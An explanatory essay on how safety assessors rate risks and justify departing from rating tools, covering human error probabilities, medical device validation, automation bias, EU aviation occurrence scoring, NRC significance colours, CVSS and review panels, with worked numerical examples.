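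Suppose a valve sticks open and an operator has to realise this and close a backup valve. Stress is high and the diagnosis is moderately complex, but everything else is normal.

| | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Moderate complexity | × 2 | × 1 |
| Result | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The total probability of failure is 0.042, or about one in 24. If there is barely enough time for the diagnosis, its multiplier rises tenfold. If there is too little time, the probability of failure is 1, however good the training is.

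Now suppose the display wrongly shows the valve as closed. SPAR-H multiplies the diagnosis figure by 50 for misleading displays, which would give a probability of 2. When three or more influences are unfavourable, the analyst therefore uses a correction, in which b is the base probability and M is the product of the multipliers:

bM / (b(M − 1) + 1)

When b is 0.01 and M is 200, one bad indicator raises a fairly good barrier's probability of failure to 0.67.

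Adding a second operator may only halve the risk of missing the stuck valve, because both operators may be standing at the same panel, looking at the same display. If each has a failure probability of 0.042 and the analyst judges the dependence between them to be high, the second operator's failure probability, given that the first has failed, is (1 + 0.042) / 2, or 0.52. Both then miss the valve about once in 46 occasions, compared with about once in 570 if they failed independently.

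The multipliers come largely from expert judgement and older methods. The International HRA Empirical Study, which the NRC and other organisations ran with the Halden simulator in Norway, tested how well such methods predict the performance of real crews. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted, without seeing the results, how licensed operators would perform in simulated accidents. In a straightforward case of a broken steam generator tube, one of 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged generator in time. Seven of the 14 failed in a harder version, where a steam line also broke and the usual radiation readings were missing. When a relief valve leaked while its indicator showed it closed, all seven crews who faced that situation missed the five-minute limit for dealing with it.

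The predictions for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, even between teams using the same method, and tended to be too optimistic about the hardest actions. A later study at an American plant's simulator had nine teams of analysts, at least two per method, and again found large differences. Much of the disagreement came from how the analysts imagined the task before they chose any numbers.

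These studies can show that a prediction is wrong more easily than they can establish the correct value, because they tested so few crews. Seven failures among 14 crews are compatible with a true failure rate from about 23% to 77%, and the American study had only four crews. Still, an assessor using a human error probability of 0.01 should check whether the rating would hold at 0.1. If it wouldn't, the safety case needs simulator results or a barrier that does not depend on the operator.

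### Why warnings come last in medical devices

ISO 14971 requires makers of medical devices to consider risk controls in a fixed order. They should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on safety information and, where appropriate, training. For free flow, a smaller drug bag would be a safer design, the automatic clamp would be a protective measure, and a label saying "close the line before opening the door" would be safety information.

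The order reflects how much each control depends on the user. A small bag limits the dose whatever the nurse does, but a label works only if the nurse sees it, understands it, remembers it during an emergency and has a free hand. Labels are also tempting because they are cheap and can be added after the design is finished.

When a maker does rely on the user, the FDA expects human factors validation. Representative users test the final design in realistic conditions by carrying out the critical tasks, which are those where a mistake could cause serious harm. If users will receive training, the participants should get similar training and some time to forget it before the test. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients at home. The maker has to investigate each error and close call, ask the participants what happened,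 and decide whether a design change would prevent it.

A human factors validation test with 15 participants can reveal a confusing button, but it is too small to establish a low error rate. If all 15 succeed, the maker can say with 95% confidence only that the probability of failure is below about 0.18. Passing the test therefore doesn't justify an assessor in assuming a probability of 0.01.

Validation usually takes an hour or two, but in service a person may have to respond to a real alarm after months of false ones. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that they checked, 89% were false.

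Nurses seem to adapt to false alarms. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when a patient's monitor had produced more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. A difficult shift could produce both the false alarms and the delay, so this does not prove that one caused the other. But a nurse who has learned that nine alarms in ten need no action has a sensible reason to finish another task first. If the pump's door alarm also sounds during routine tubing changes, the maker should measure nurses' response to it on a ward where they have heard these false alarms for months.

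### People who check automated systems

A person supervising automation that is usually right has little reason to look for errors. Sherry (2025) argues that aviation's test criteria date from the 1960s, when operators made the decisions and commanded the equipment. Operators now mostly monitor the equipment and step in when something goes wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

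In an early experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid missed some events. Students using it caught only 59% of those events, while students without it caught 97%, although the gauges showed both groups the same information.

Expertise helps people resist wrong automated suggestions, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

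| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists failed to catch about 54% of the AI's wrong suggestions. Some would have misread those images without any suggestion, so the AI did not cause every error. This makes little difference to the barrier claim, because the wrong answer got through either way.

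Training people to use AI does not necessarily protect them from its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with a language model's advice, which they were free to ignore. Doctors who received sound advice scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%.

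The study tested doctors on written cases rather than patients, with errors in half the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate. It is hard to know which way this biases the result. Frequent errors might make doctors more suspicious than they would be at work, where a system may be right hundreds of times in a row before it makes a dangerous mistake. A maker that wants credit for a human checker should therefore insert known errors into ordinary work, at a low rate and with a safe way to intercept them, and count how many the checker finds.

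## How rating tools turn barriers into a score

Before lowering a score because of a barrier, an assessor needs to know whether the score already accounts for that barrier. When a European aviation authority scores a near-collision, its analysts have to state which barriers remained. The standard score for a software flaw in a hospital's pumps, however, doesn't account for the hospital's own barriers.

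### The European scheme for aviation occurrences

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2024), counted 11,144 reports about 6,852 occurrences in 2023. Over the decade to 2023, only 22% of occurrences were accidents. EASA and national authorities must use the European Risk Classification Scheme to judge how serious an occurrence was. Airlines and other organisations can choose whether to use it.

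Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), analysts rate the accident that could have happened and how close it came to happening, whatever the actual outcome.

The analyst first rates severity by choosing one of ten types of accident, such as a collision in the air, a fire or an aircraft leaving the runway, and estimating how many people could have died. More than 100 possible deaths gives the letter X, 20 to 100 gives S, 2 to 19 gives M, one gives I, and injuries alone give E. The letter A means that no accident was likely. Some types of accident have a maximum letter, which for an aircraft leaving the runway is S, even if 300 people are on board.

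The analyst then works out how much protection was left, using eight weighted barriers in a fixed order. The last column of the table shows the best rating a large aircraft can get after a near-collision, depending on which barrier prevented the collision.

| Barrier | Weight | Best rating if this barrier stopped the collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design and maintenance of aircraft and equipment | 5 | X9, green |
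| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 | X6, green |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 | X5, green |
| 4. People noticing the danger and acting | 2 | X4, yellow |
| 5. Warning systems, and people's response to them | 3 | X3, yellow |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | X1, red |
| 7. Protections, including "providence" | 1 | X1, red |
| 8. Low energy, for accidents such as damage on the ground | 1 | Does not apply |

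The analyst marks the barrier that prevented the accident as "Stopped". Earlier barriers get no credit, because the occurrence had already got past them. The analyst marks each later barrier as "Remaining Known", "Remaining Assumed", "Failed Known", "Failed Assumed" or "Not Applicable". The analyst then adds up the weights of the barriers that stopped the accident or remained, halves the sum and rounds up. This gives a score from 0 (the accident happened) to 9 (nearly all the protection was left).

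Suppose two aircraft are converging, one of them with 180 people on board. Their collision warning systems tell one crew to climb and the other to descend, and both crews obey. The letter is X. The warning systems stopped the collision, which adds 3. The analyst assumes that the crews could still have swerved at the last moment, which adds 1 for late recovery, and that the aircraft might have missed each other anyway, which adds 1 for protections. A sum of 5 gives a score of 3. The rating is X3, which is yellow (elevated risk) and has a numerical value of 1,000.

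If the analyst treats both late recovery and protections as failed, the sum is 3 and the rating becomes X2, which is red and has a value of 10,000. Treating only one of them as failed also gives X2, because a sum of 4 has the same score of 2. The yellow rating therefore depends on assuming that neither failed.

An assumed barrier gets the same credit as a known one. An analyst who has no information about late recovery can mark it as "Remaining Assumed" or "Failed Assumed", and in this case the choice changes the value tenfold. The label at least shows a reviewer where the analyst was guessing, so the reviewer can recalculate the value with every assumed barrier treated as failed and see whether the colour changes.

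The guesses also affect totals, because authorities can add the numerical values of many occurrences to compare types of accident. Rating twenty near-collisions X2 instead of X3 raises their total from 20,000 to 200,000. In the foreword to EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025), the agency's director, Florian Guillermet, calls the method "still quite new" and says only limited data are available so far.

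Adding the weights also implicitly assumes that the barriers fail independently. Each extra point on the score divides the numerical value by ten, and it takes two units of weight to gain a point, so adding weights is much like multiplying failure probabilities. On this reading, a warning system cuts the risk about 32-fold, late recovery cuts it about threefold, and the two together cut it 100-fold. But the same pilots have to respond to the warning and make the late recovery, so a crew that misunderstands the situation could fail at both.

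The regulation gives no failure data to support the weights, and a well-tested warning system gets no more weight than a poor one. This is reasonable for sorting thousands of reports, but the weights don't show how reliable any particular barrier is. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) required national authorities to send their first reports on the scheme's use to the Commission and EASA on 31 March 2026, and requires new reports every five years. The authorities' experience should help show how well the scheme works.

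### Two other aviation tools and conversion between them

Many airlines already had their own method. An industry group called Airline Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) developed an event risk classification based on two questions. If the event had become an accident, what would have been the most credible outcome? How effective were the remaining barriers? The answers determine a cell in a four-by-four matrix, with values from 1 to 2,500.

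For the most severe outcomes, the standard values are 50 if the remaining barriers were effective, 102 if limited, 500 if minimal and 2,500 if not effective. The near-collision would score 102 or 500, depending on what the analyst thought of late recovery and luck. This is quicker than scoring eight barriers, but a reader can't tell from the number alone which barriers the analyst had in mind.

In its guidance *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, considers the method far less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix. Analysts don't have to estimate how likely the event was, because it has already happened. This is an advantage, but ICAO gives no figures for how often analysts agree about the remaining barriers. It also warns that the method is unsuitable for predicting future risks, that each organisation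 needs a barrier model for its own kind of work, and that nobody has reviewed the method since 2010.

Air traffic controllers' organisations use Eurocontrol's Risk Analysis Tool. Analysts assess the ground side (the controllers, their procedures and their equipment) and the response in the air. The two assessments together give an overall letter, from A for a serious incident to E for no effect on safety.

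The tool labels this letter "severity", which is confusing because the letter mainly reflects how well the barriers worked and how close the aircraft came to an accident. In the European scheme, the number reflects this, and severity means how many people could have died. An authority converting a score therefore uses Eurocontrol's letter to find the European number, and gets the European letter from the type of occurrence and the weight class of the aircraft.

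ARMS scores convert in a similar way, and the rating for remaining barriers supplies the European number. Direct conversion fails if the report is incomplete. If it leaves out the aircraft's weight class, someone has to work out the European letter by hand from the likely type of accident and the number of people who could have died. If it gives only the ground half of a Eurocontrol score, someone has to work out the European number from the barriers. The European Commission rules out converting Eurocontrol scores for events that concern only the air traffic system, such as EASA's example of a broken antenna.

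ARMS has four classes of barrier effectiveness, so its users cannot make all the distinctions that the ten European scores allow, and converting their ratings to European scores cannot add those distinctions. When two converted reports have the same rating, the analysts may have had quite different barriers in mind.

### Colours for nuclear plants

NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses a model of the whole plant. Its inspectors look for performance deficiencies, where the operator failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the failure. For reactor safety problems, analysts estimate how much a deficiency raised the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets the thresholds for converting that increase into a colour.

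| Colour | Rise in core damage frequency per year | Significance since May 2026 | Significance in the 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low | Very low |
| White | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | Up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate | Substantial |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High | High |

The thresholds for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter. The numbers are the same as in NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2020), but two of the descriptions are now milder. A reader could easily think a "moderate" finding from 2026 was similar to a "low to moderate" one from 2020, although the first is yellow and the second white.

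A simplified example with invented numbers shows how barriers enter the calculation. A plant loses outside power once in 50 years. It has two diesel generators, and both fail on 0.2% of those occasions. If one is already broken, the other fails on 3%. Without either diesel, the operators still prevent core damage nine times in ten. The core damage frequency from loss of power is then:

both diesels available: 0.02 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.000004 per year

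one diesel broken: 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.00006 per year

The difference is 0.000056 per year, which the analyst multiplies by the fraction of the year the diesel was broken. Three days (3/365) gives about 0.5 in a million, which is green. Thirty days gives 4.6 in a million, which is white, and 100 days gives 15 in a million, which is yellow.

The multiplication already includes the second diesel and the operators. An assessor who argued for a lower colour because the second diesel was working would be counting it twice. A better argument would be that 3% is too high for that particular diesel, but that argument would need supporting test results.

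The argument can also raise the rating. The 3% is right only if whatever broke the first diesel could not also have damaged the second. If nobody knows why the first one failed, and 4% of each diesel's failures come from shared causes (which is consistent with the 0.2% for the pair), the second fails on nearly 7% of occasions. Three days without the first diesel then raises the frequency by about 1.1 in a million, which is rated white instead of green.

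The number of days can be just as uncertain, because analysts may not know when a hidden failure began. In that case, the rule in the 2020 edition was to count half the time since the equipment was last shown to work, plus any repair time. If a diesel passed a test 60 days ago and is found broken today, it would count as broken for 30 days plus the repair time. The 2026 edition leaves the details to a separate handbook.

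Inspectors first answer screening questions and use the plant model only for some problems. NRC revised these questions in May 2026 to make the results more consistent. Some of them already take barriers into account. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the example of a valve that should seal the containment building but does not work. If another valve in the same line works and the isolation route is otherwise sound, the finding is green. The finding is also green if a safety system could still do its job only because of repairs or compensating measures. If the system needed no such help, the deficiency is minor and does not count as a finding.

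Operators in other countries have adopted the method with their own software and settings. *Experiences from using a tool for analyzing the significance of events* (Sörman, Trull and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at the Sanmen nuclear plant in China. In its example, a diesel generator fails to run and is unavailable for three days. The user answers questions about the affected system, selects the failure in the plant model and gets a colour.

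In early tests at Sanmen, the calculated increases in risk were all very low. Sörman and colleagues, some of whom work for the software's supplier, took this as a sign of a calibration error, and the plant changed its settings. They may have been right, but Sanmen's AP1000 reactors do not depend on diesels for emergency cooling, so a broken diesel there may really add very little risk. If so, changing the settings to get more colours would make the ratings look more informative while weakening their link to core damage.

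### Scores for flaws in device software

Security specialists usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), published by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Its base score, from 0 to 10, describes the flaw itself and is supposed to be the same for everyone who has the affected product.

Suppose an attacker can change an infusion pump's settings over a network, without a password and without help from a user. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the analyst gives each feature of the attack a number. Reaching the pump over any network counts 0.85, an easy attack 0.77, no password 0.85 and no help from a user 0.85. Full control over the accuracy of the pump's data counts 0.56. Assuming that the attack affects only the pump's own software, exposes no secrets and does not shut the pump down, the formula is:

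6.42 × 0.56 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 7.48

The analyst rounds up to 7.5, which is in the "high" band. The formula doesn't take the hospital into account, so the base score is 7.5 whether the pumps are on an isolated network or open to the internet, and whether they deliver vitamins or heart drugs.

CVSS also has an environmental score, which lets a hospital replace some of these numbers with its own. If an attacker must first get onto the pumps' isolated local network, the 0.85 for the network becomes 0.62. If accurate settings are especially important, the hospital multiplies the 0.56 by 1.5.

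| The hospital's circumstances | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Base score, with nothing known about the hospital | 7.5 | High |
| Isolated network, accuracy of ordinary importance | 6.5 | Medium |
| Open network, accuracy especially important | 9.3 | Critical |
| Isolated network, accuracy especially important | 8.3 | High |

An assessor who adjusts the score for the hospital's circumstances should include all of them. The isolated network alone could justify lowering the score from 7.5 to 6.5, but if the pump delivers heart drugs, counting both factors raises it to 8.3. The assessor also has to show that the network is isolated, with no forgotten laptop or supplier's connection linking it to the outside.

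Even the environmental score in version 3.1 does not measure harm to patients directly. Full control over a pump's dose settings counts 0.56, the same as full control over the text on a website. In its 2016 guidance on the cybersecurity of devices already in use, the FDA asks makers to consider both how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how badly it could hurt a patient. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, wrote a guide to applying CVSS to medical devices, and the FDA approved the guide as a development tool in 2020. Version 4.0 of CVSS, published in 2023, added ways to record effects on human safety.

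### What matrices get wrong

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid of coloured cells with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can also put very different risks in the same cell, or give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

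That last error is easy to reproduce. Suppose a hospital calls a hazard "occasional" if it harms someone more than once in 1,000 infusions and "rare" if it happens less often, and calls any harm that adds more than ten days in hospital "serious". One hazard happens once in 900 infusions and adds 11 days. Another happens once in 1,100 and adds 90. Both are serious, but the first gets a higher rating because it is occasional and the second is rare. Yet per 1,000 infusions, the first adds about 12 days in hospital and the second about 82.

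Cox found that risk matrices can be worse than choosing at random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. This pattern is common in safety work, where small mishaps far outnumber disasters. He concluded only that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them, not that everyone should abandon them.

The European aviation scheme avoids some of these problems. Its colours match its numerical values, with every red rating worth at least 5,000, every yellow one between 50 and 1,000, and every green one 10 or less. But the values still change in sharp steps. Raising the sum of the weights from 3 to 4 changes nothing, while raising it to 5 cuts the value tenfold. An analyst who is unsure about one more barrier therefore has much more influence over the result at a sum of 4 than at 3.

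### How far raters agree

A tool with exact arithmetic can still give inconsistent ratings if people answer its questions differently. NRC made repeatability a founding aim of its colour system, but acknowledges that some of the system's tools rely on its staff's expert judgement.

Simple agreement can make raters look more consistent than they are. Suppose two inspectors each rate 90% of findings green and the rest white. If they rated at random in those proportions, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often report a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

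kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the inspectors agree on 90% of findings, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Forrey, Pedersen and Schneider (2007) measured agreement between raters using a widely used American index of medication errors, which classifies an error by whether it reached the patient and how much harm it did. They found a kappa of 0.61, conventionally considered substantial. Agreement may well be lower for events such as near-collisions, because raters have to imagine the accident that could have happened and the barriers that might have prevented it.

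People rate flaws with CVSS less consistently than its decimal scores imply. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they disagreed about particular features of common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% changed their own severity ratings for flaws from the first survey, so differences in training or employer cannot fully explain the inconsistency. An online survey gives people less information and less reason to be careful than real work does. Most users saw the problems with CVSS but still considered it useful.

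When an assessor rates risk one class below the suggested rating, the gap may be no larger than the usual difference between two raters, or between one rater's answers on different days. An organisation can check this by asking a second person to rate the same case without seeing either result. If that person arrives at the suggested rating, the assessor should be able to identify which answer in the tool they would change and the evidence for changing it.

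## How assessors justify a rating below the tool's, and what they must record

An override is a final rating that differs from the suggested one because a person decided it should. Assessors who want a lower rating can correct a wrong input, credit a barrier the tool leaves out, or replace the tool's result with their own judgement.

One nuclear plant's diesel generator was broken for 30 days. The plant model gave a rise in core damage frequency of 4.6 in a million per year, which is rated white because green ends at 1 in a million.

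| Route to a lower rating | Argument for green | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an input | The diesel was broken for five days, not 30 | A log showing that it ran at full load five days before staff found it broken |
| Credit a missing barrier | Staff could have connected a portable generator | Timed drills, proof that the generator was on site and working, and a check that the model really leaves it out |
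| Set the result aside | The plant is well run, and white seems harsh | Hard to say |

Correcting an input is the easiest way to defend a lower rating. With five days instead of 30, the same formula gives 0.8 in a million, and a reviewer can check both the log and the arithmetic. But the log must record a test that would have revealed the fault. If the diesel failed because its fuel pump could not keep up at full load, a successful start without any load five days earlier does not justify replacing the 30 days with five.

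Crediting the portable generator takes more work, because someone has to estimate how often it would have prevented core damage after everything else had failed.

| How often the portable generator works | Rise in core damage frequency per year | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.6 in a million | White |
| 70% of the time | 1.4 in a million | White |
| 80% of the time | 0.9 in a million | Green |
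| 90% of the time | 0.5 in a million | Green |

The colour changes at about 78%. By the formula for failure-free tests, 13 successful drills in a row would support that figure with 95% confidence, provided the drills resemble real conditions. Plants often lose outside power in storms, so drills on calm afternoons may not be representative. The assessor also has to find out why the model assumes that operators prevent core damage nine times in ten without either diesel. If they do it partly by connecting the portable generator, the model already includes the generator.

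Setting the tool's result aside is the hardest to defend because it gives a reviewer nothing to check. "The plant is well run" would fit almost any finding at a plant with a good reputation, and no test result could prove it wrong. NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) says that managers' opinions of an operator's programmes had made the agency's older oversight decisions quite subjective. The agency now gives no credit against a finding for good performance elsewhere. It seems to have had a similar problem with security findings. NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026) says that management discretion had produced inconsistent results, so the agency replaced it with a decision tree.

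Models leave things out, and an experienced engineer's feeling that a result is wrong may be the first sign of it. That feeling is a reason to look for a wrong input or a missing barrier, which the engineer can then correct in the model instead of setting the result aside. If a thorough search finds nothing, the engineer should probably trust the feeling less.

### Changing an aviation rating within the scheme

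European law does not let aviation authorities set aside the result of the European Risk Classification Scheme. When an airline reports an occurrence, it has to include a risk classification. Under Regulation 376/2014, the national authority or EASA must review that classification, amend it if necessary and endorse it, in accordance with the scheme. The authority can disagree with the airline only about the answers to the scheme's questions, such as which barrier stopped the accident.

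In the earlier near-collision example, suppose the airline chose the red rating, X2, because it thought that neither a last-moment swerve nor luck would have helped. To lower the rating to yellow, the authority has to find that both barriers remained. Radar tracks might show that the aircraft would have missed each other anyway, which supports counting luck as a barrier. For the swerve, the authority would need something like a cockpit recording showing that the crew could see the other aircraft. If it has only the radar tracks, the rating stays red, even if everyone involved thinks the event was minor.

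This keeps ratings comparable between countries, but an authority that thinks the scheme's weights are wrong must apply them until the European Commission changes them.

### Why US nuclear staff must keep a colour they dislike

NRC has a separate procedure for rating findings with qualitative criteria, which organises engineering judgement under set headings. Staff may not switch to it on the grounds that the plant model's result seems too high or too low. They must instead keep the finding's colour rating and seek a deviation from the Action Matrix, the table that links a plant's ratings to the regulator's response. NRC defines a deviation as any regulatory action outside the range that the table gives for the plant's level of performance.

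The current table, which NRC issued in May 2026, shows what is at stake for the operator.

| The plant's ratings | What the regulator normally does |
|---|---|
| All green, or white only for problems the operator found itself | Routine inspections |
| White | An extra inspection of how the operator explained and fixed the problem |
| One yellow | A larger inspection, with an independent look at how far the problem extends |
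| One red, or several yellow | A much broader inspection, including the plant's safety culture, and binding follow-up on the operator's commitments |

If managers think a white finding does not deserve an extra inspection because the operator has already replaced the broken diesel, they can argue for skipping the inspection, but the finding remains white. This keeps the judgment of how dangerous the problem was separate from the decision about what to do. Otherwise, managers who wanted to spare the operator an inspection might claim that the diesel had not mattered much.

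The agency also requires staff who disagree with the result of the screening questions to take the matter to a review board and then get approval from the director of reactor oversight, according to NRC. In all the examples given, staff want to treat a problem more seriously than the result indicates, but the rule covers any disagreement with the result.

NRC wants deviations from instructions such as flowcharts to be extremely rare. Staff must justify and document each one, and make sure that it neither creates a new threshold for a colour nor serves as a precedent. They should also ask for the instructions to be clarified, which is sensible because a tool that repeatedly needs the same override has a fault.

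### When judgement is allowed

Staff may use the qualitative criteria when another procedure tells them to, or when no other procedure suits the finding and a planning panel agrees. The agency created the criteria in 2006, after reviews in 2002 showed that its numerical tools handled some findings poorly. NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* gives two examples. Analysts once knew too little about how reliable portable emergency equipment was, or how well people would operate it outside the control room. The procedure for radioactive shipments did not cover incorrectly packaged ones.

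The assessor begins with a rough evaluation to rule out some of the colours. It uses cautious assumptions, such as giving little or no credit for actions that might have restored the failed equipment. If the finding is still green, the assessor records the method and result in the inspection report and stops. Otherwise, the assessor fills in a table with seven attributes and a basis for each. The right-hand column below gives invented entries that would support a lower rating for the broken diesel.

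| Attribute | What the assessor considers | Entry that could support a lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | How far the problem weakened the plant's layers of protection | The second diesel has its own fuel, cooling and controls |
| Safety margin | How much spare capacity was left | The diesel could still carry the emergency load, though not its full rated load |
| Extent of condition | Whether other equipment has the same problem | Engineers opened the second diesel's fuel pump and found no wear |
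| Degree of degradation | How bad the problem was | The diesel started normally and lost power only after six hours |
| Exposure time | How long it lasted | The diesel passed a full-load test five days earlier |
| Recovery actions | Whether staff could have restored the function | Staff had a spare pump and a written procedure, and had practised the repair |
| Additional attributes | Anything else clearly connected to safety | Blank, unless other decision-makers would be likely to raise the same point |

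For additional attributes, NRC asks staff to consider whether other people making the decision could reasonably be expected to bring up the same factor. This is a good test for any override. A factor that only one assessor would think of may still be right, but it makes the rating depend on who takes part in the assessment.

The table has no weights, so two panels could read identical entries and choose different colours. The agency started work on a more formal, numerical way of combining the attributes but dropped it for a smaller update, partly because staff were using the criteria less often. NRC also warns that the rough evaluation contains deliberate bias, which people have to allow for if they use it as a starting point. An assessor who begins from a pessimistic "yellow" and moves down one step to "white" may only have corrected for the pessimism, which gives no reason to move down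 another step.

### Credit for recovery and the problem of counting twice

NRC's *Technical Basis and Examples of Integrated Risk-Informed Approach Using Qualitative Measures*, a staff concept paper that never had the force of a rule, proposed a way to combine numbers and judgement for new reactors. One of its hypothetical examples shows how much a single credit can matter. Poor maintenance leaves an emergency feedwater pump out of action for three months before anyone notices. The plant model gives a rise in risk of 7.7 in a million, which is rated white.

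The staff then apply judgement. The plant has three other pumps, so it has not lost a whole layer of protection, but one of them may have the same problem. The pump was also out of action for more than twice as long as the plant's operating rules allow. Weighing these facts, the staff raise the finding to yellow. In a second version of the example, the operator shows that the model had left out a backup pump that was in place and in good condition. With credit for that pump, the finding is white.

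The credit only returns the finding to the colour the model gave it. It applies only if the equipment is in place and tested, people have enough guidance to operate it, and the numerical analysis has not already included the equipment. The credit can't make up for the complete loss of more than one layer of protection, because little is known about how such improvised measures would perform.

The paper's method seems to break its own rule against double counting. The model multiplies the risk by the time the pump was broken, and the staff then count that time again as a reason to raise the rating. In another example, valves in a cooling system are stuck for a year. The model rates the finding white, but the staff use judgement to raise it to yellow, even after giving credit for another way of opening the valves. They note that this result depends mainly on the year-long duration, and that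 the finding would have stayed white if the valves had been stuck for a month. They acknowledge that the two measures of time may overlap, but keep both.

That error makes a rating too high, but the same mistake can just as easily make one too low. An assessor filling in the table for the diesel might mention the healthy second diesel under defence in depth, again under extent of condition, and again under safety margin. The table would then appear to give three separate reasons for a lower rating, although all three entries rest on the same fact.

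NRC tells staff not to leave a known error in place, even if they think another error cancels it. If the 30 days are too long and the second diesel's failure rate is too low, the analyst has to correct both. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the errors cancel, and someone who later corrects only one will make the result worse.

### The review panel

A panel must approve any rating above green. NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026) gives the panel four voting members: a manager from the office that made the finding, one from the oversight programme, one from the relevant technical division and one from enforcement. Before they meet, a risk analyst who did not do the calculation has at least five working days to check it. The analyst considers whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether other assumptions would be equally valid, and whether the result is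 consistent with similar findings.

The panel decides by consensus, meaning every member can at least generally accept the result. If they can't agree, each writes a page on the points in dispute and they meet again, usually within two weeks. If they still can't agree, the question goes to more senior managers. Writing the page is useful even if nobody changes their mind, because members have to identify the assumption they disagree about.

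The panel works from a form. NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process*, in the edition that took effect in January 2025, requires the analyst to list every influential assumption that could reasonably have more than one value, and to recalculate the result with the alternatives, including combinations of them. For the diesel, the doubtful values might be the time (five or 30 days) and the portable generator's success rate (70% or 90%). Three of the four combinations are green, and 30 days with 70% is white, at 1.4 in a million. The panel can then see that a reliable log entry showing five days would make the result green at either success rate, so the success rate would matter only if the log turned out to be wrong.

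If reasonable assumptions could move the result across several colours, the panel can issue a preliminary rating of "greater than green" and list the information it still needs.

The analyst also records on the form any peer reviewer recommendations they did not follow, any operator views that differ from the staff's, and the reasons in each case. They list every qualitative consideration and whether it raises the risk, lowers it or has no effect. This makes it harder to list only the considerations that move the risk in one direction.

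The agency sends the operator a letter with the preliminary rating. The operator has 40 days from receiving it to respond in writing or at a conference, which is normally open to the public. If the agency rejects the operator's arguments, it must explain why in the final letter. An operator that does not respond loses its right to appeal.

NRC staff must justify any rating above green, but they do not have to prove each assumption, and the process is not a negotiation. In practice, an operator that wants a lower colour usually has to bring better evidence than the staff had.

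NRC requires a final panel when a finding changes to another colour above green. For a drop to green, the panel is optional and NRC advises keeping it for unusual cases, although the main chapter of the manual describes the panel as the body that decides. This saves time on minor problems, but drops to green may get the least review even though they end further scrutiny.

### One argument that worked and one that failed

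In March 2013, workers at Arkansas Nuclear One were moving a generator stator weighing hundreds of tons when the lifting frame collapsed. One worker died. Unit 1, which was shut down for refuelling, lost its outside power, and Unit 2 shut down automatically. A year later, the NRC gave Unit 1 a preliminary rating of red and Unit 2 a preliminary rating of yellow. Entergy, the operator, presented further information at a conference, and in June 2014 the agency settled on yellow for both. The staff had revised their estimate of the risk at Unit 1 and applied the usual thresholds to it. Under the current Action Matrix, a single red finding, unlike a single yellow one, puts a plant among those that get the broadest inspections.

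The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had less success contesting a finding about a valve at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. In October 2010, the valve would not open when operators tried to use one of Unit 1's cooling loops. It may have been stuck for more than a year. TVA blamed a manufacturing defect. That argument could have removed the finding altogether, because the colour system covers only problems the operator could reasonably have foreseen and corrected. The NRC concluded that TVA should have found the fault sooner, rated the finding red in May 2011, and rejected TVA's appeal that August.

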